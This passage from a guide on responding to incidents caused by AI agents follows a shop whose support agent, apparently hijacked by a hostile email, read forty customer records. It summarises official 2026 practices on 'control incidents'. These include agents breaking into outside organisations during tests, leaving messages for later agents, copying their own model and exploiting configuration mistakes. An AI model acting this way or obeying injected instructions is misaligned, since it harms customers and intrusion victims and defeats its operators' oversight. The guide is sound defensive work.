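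Investigators then need copies of the records, which in ordinary incidents include disk images, files and the contents of a computer's working memory. CISA advises teams to practise collecting these quickly. For an agent, the records also include the complete session record and the saved notes. A supplier may hold some of the logs and delete them after a few weeks. Where possible, one person should start copying while another revokes access, because closing an account can lock investigators out of its records.

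Investigators can often run a piece of malware in isolation and watch it repeat its behavior, but they may not be able to do this with an agent. If an agent obeys a hostile email in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty reruns will all look harmless. Even a rerun that reproduces the attack shows only that the agent can behave that way. The original records are the only good evidence of what it did during the incident, and later testing can't replace them if the harness didn't keep them.

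### Repairing the damage and restarting

To find what was affected, investigators list everything the agent read, everything it changed, and the people and other agents that relied on its output. Those people and agents are easy to overlook. Staff may have sent a customer a draft based on the false note, and another agent may have copied the note into its own memory. Every session since the note first appeared is suspect, even if it set off no alert. Investigators should also search the mailbox for similar emails, although a reworded one may not match the search.

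The shop can then restore the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and memory to a known version from before the attack. In an ordinary incident, the team would also patch the flaw that let the attacker in, but no patch removes the model's weakness, so the restored agent would be just as likely to obey the same email. The team therefore has to restrict the agent more than before, for example by giving it a database tool that returns only the sender's own orders. The model may also have changed if the supplier has withdrawn the old version.

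An agent's memory is awkward to restore. Deleting only the false note might leave paraphrases of it elsewhere, while restoring an old copy loses every legitimate note written since. The shop could erase all its agent's notes, since they are short and the tickets are still on file. A company whose agent has built up a year of notes on how its projects work would lose more by doing this.

The shop may then have to notify the data protection regulator, because the forty customers' data may have left the shop. UK and EU law generally gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of such a breach to report it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop may have to report before it knows why the agent acted. It should also tell the supplier of the model or tool, because other customers may be open to the same attack. In the United States, a law on reporting incidents in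 critical infrastructure has yet to take full effect. Its detailed rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

Deciding when to restart is harder than in an ordinary incident because the team can't wait until it has removed the cause. A reasonable test is whether the damage would now be acceptable if the same attack succeeded. The administrator can send the original email and many variations to a test copy of the agent, and check that the database blocks access to the forty records even when the model tries to retrieve them. The agent could then return with a tenth of the tickets and no web tool. The manager responsible for the agent should make the decision, since the person who built it may be too confident in the repair.

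Official guidance on ordinary incidents doesn't yet cover much of this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists an update to SP 800-61, the institute's general incident response guidelines, as future work. NIST also plans to work on collecting evidence and on who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. That division of responsibility matters a great deal to a small company, which might discover during an incident that neither it nor its supplier kept the tool results.

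### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the most detailed official advice on incidents caused by agents themselves. The agencies published it in October, after several AI companies disclosed over the summer that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's preferred term for AI, so the title doesn't limit the practices to systems more capable than people.

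The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

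A control incident is one caused by an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its data. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. But a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a machine.

A footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so the attack on the shop's agent would not count as a control incident. The distinction helps with statistics and with choosing a remedy, but it is less useful in the first hour, when the administrator knows that the agent read forty records but not why. The first steps therefore have to be the same whether or not prompt injection was the cause.

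The ten practices fall into five stages. The last column of the table suggests how a company like the shop might apply them.

| Stage | Practices | At the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit the agent to couriers' websites, and make sure two people know how to stop it |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Set an alert for unusual lookups, then trigger it on purpose |
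| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Copy the session's records and pause the agent |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Test the new restrictions on a copy |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Tell customers, the regulator and the supplier |

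Much of the first practice is conventional security: least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a monitored gateway for any connection an agent needs. Other recommendations address how agents behave. The agencies want developers to use infrastructure only once where possible and limit communication between agents, so that agents can't leave messages for later ones. They also want clear instructions about the limits of a task and a written policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, with software to enforce them. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

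The second practice is for organisations to define severity levels, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders and work with independent auditors. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so two companies could grade the same incident differently.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also want executives to be told about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. Human checks will therefore probably have to concentrate on samples and serious alerts.

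The seventh practice seems the one most likely to have prevented harm during the summer, because OpenAI had paused the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion but restarted them within days.

All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies address them mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says the main concern is unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. In its press release, however, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The narrower description fits the contents better. A shop with one support agent needs a tested way to stop it as much as any laboratory does, but has little use for advice on preventing agents from copying their own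 model.

### What about the organisations an agent breaks into?

In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response for cloud systems, and so has an interest in persuading potential victims that they need more protection.

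The eighth of the agencies' ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, and the second includes a channel through which outsiders can report an incident or supply information. Both are tasks for the organisation that runs the agent, and none of the ten is addressed to the affected organisation. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't use them to make a developer hand over its logs.

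A reporting channel also helps only victims who know about the intrusion and whom to contact. Some victims of the Claude models hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Hugging Face didn't at first know whose model was responsible. Parnes's criticism therefore fairly describes a gap, but it is a weaker criticism of the document itself, because the agencies wrote it for developers.

Victims can already use NIST's general advice on incident response, whether the intruder is a person or an agent. CISA's alert, published two days before the article, also mostly applies. It concerns agents directed by criminals, which CISA found make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Its advice to patch systems, divide networks, store logs separately and watch for bursts of activity should work equally well against a laboratory's runaway agent. But this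 guidance can't give victims the agent's own record of what it took and where it put it. Only the developer has that record, so a duty to share it promptly would help victims more than another list of precautions.

### The recurring work

An agent that was safe when the shop approved it may not stay that way. Its permissions grow, suppliers change their tools, and the employee who knew how to stop it leaves. The security team therefore has work to do for as long as the agent runs. For a small company, a schedule might look like this:

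| Work | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Review samples of sessions | Weekly | Read some that raised no alert, and some that staff approved |
| Review permissions | Every three months, and when the agent's job changes | Remove access it hasn't used, and confirm who owns it |
| Retest | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions | Run the saved attacks, then add new ones |
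| Rehearse shutdown | Twice a year, and when responsible staff change | Stop the agent, revoke its keys and restore it |
| Retire | When nobody needs it or nobody will take responsibility for it | Close its accounts and remove it from the registry |

The intervals are a starting point. Checks should be more frequent for an agent that can move money, and could be less frequent for one that only drafts replies from public information.

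The permission review should start with which tools the agent has used. If the support agent hasn't opened a courier's website in three months, the administrator can remove the web tool and see whether anyone complains. Some rarely used tools are essential, such as one for handling product recalls, so the administrator should ask the support staff before removing a tool.

Retesting is the easiest task to miss, because the change that calls for it may come from a supplier. The shop can ask for notice of new models and have the harness record the model's version, so that a change shows up even if the notice doesn't arrive. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions also changes its security, though the employee who adds it may not think of it that way.

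A shutdown rehearsal should use the real controls at a quiet time of day. The administrator records the time from the alert to the agent's last tool call, and how many calls it makes in between. Then they try the old keys to check that the mailbox and database reject them. Somebody other than the usual administrator should run the rehearsal at least once, using only the written instructions. The rehearsal should also test whether support staff can answer tickets without the agent. After a year or two of relying on it, they may have forgotten how to look up a parcel, and the manager will then be reluctant to stop the agent during an incident.

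When a company retires an agent, the administrator has to revoke its keys, disconnect its MCP servers, delete its memory and tell anyone whose work depended on it. Switching the agent off is not enough, because its tokens may still work, as former users of Drift discovered, and an email may still trigger a session if nobody has removed the connection. The company should keep the logs for as long as its retention rules require, because an investigator may not hear about a leak until months after the agent is retired.
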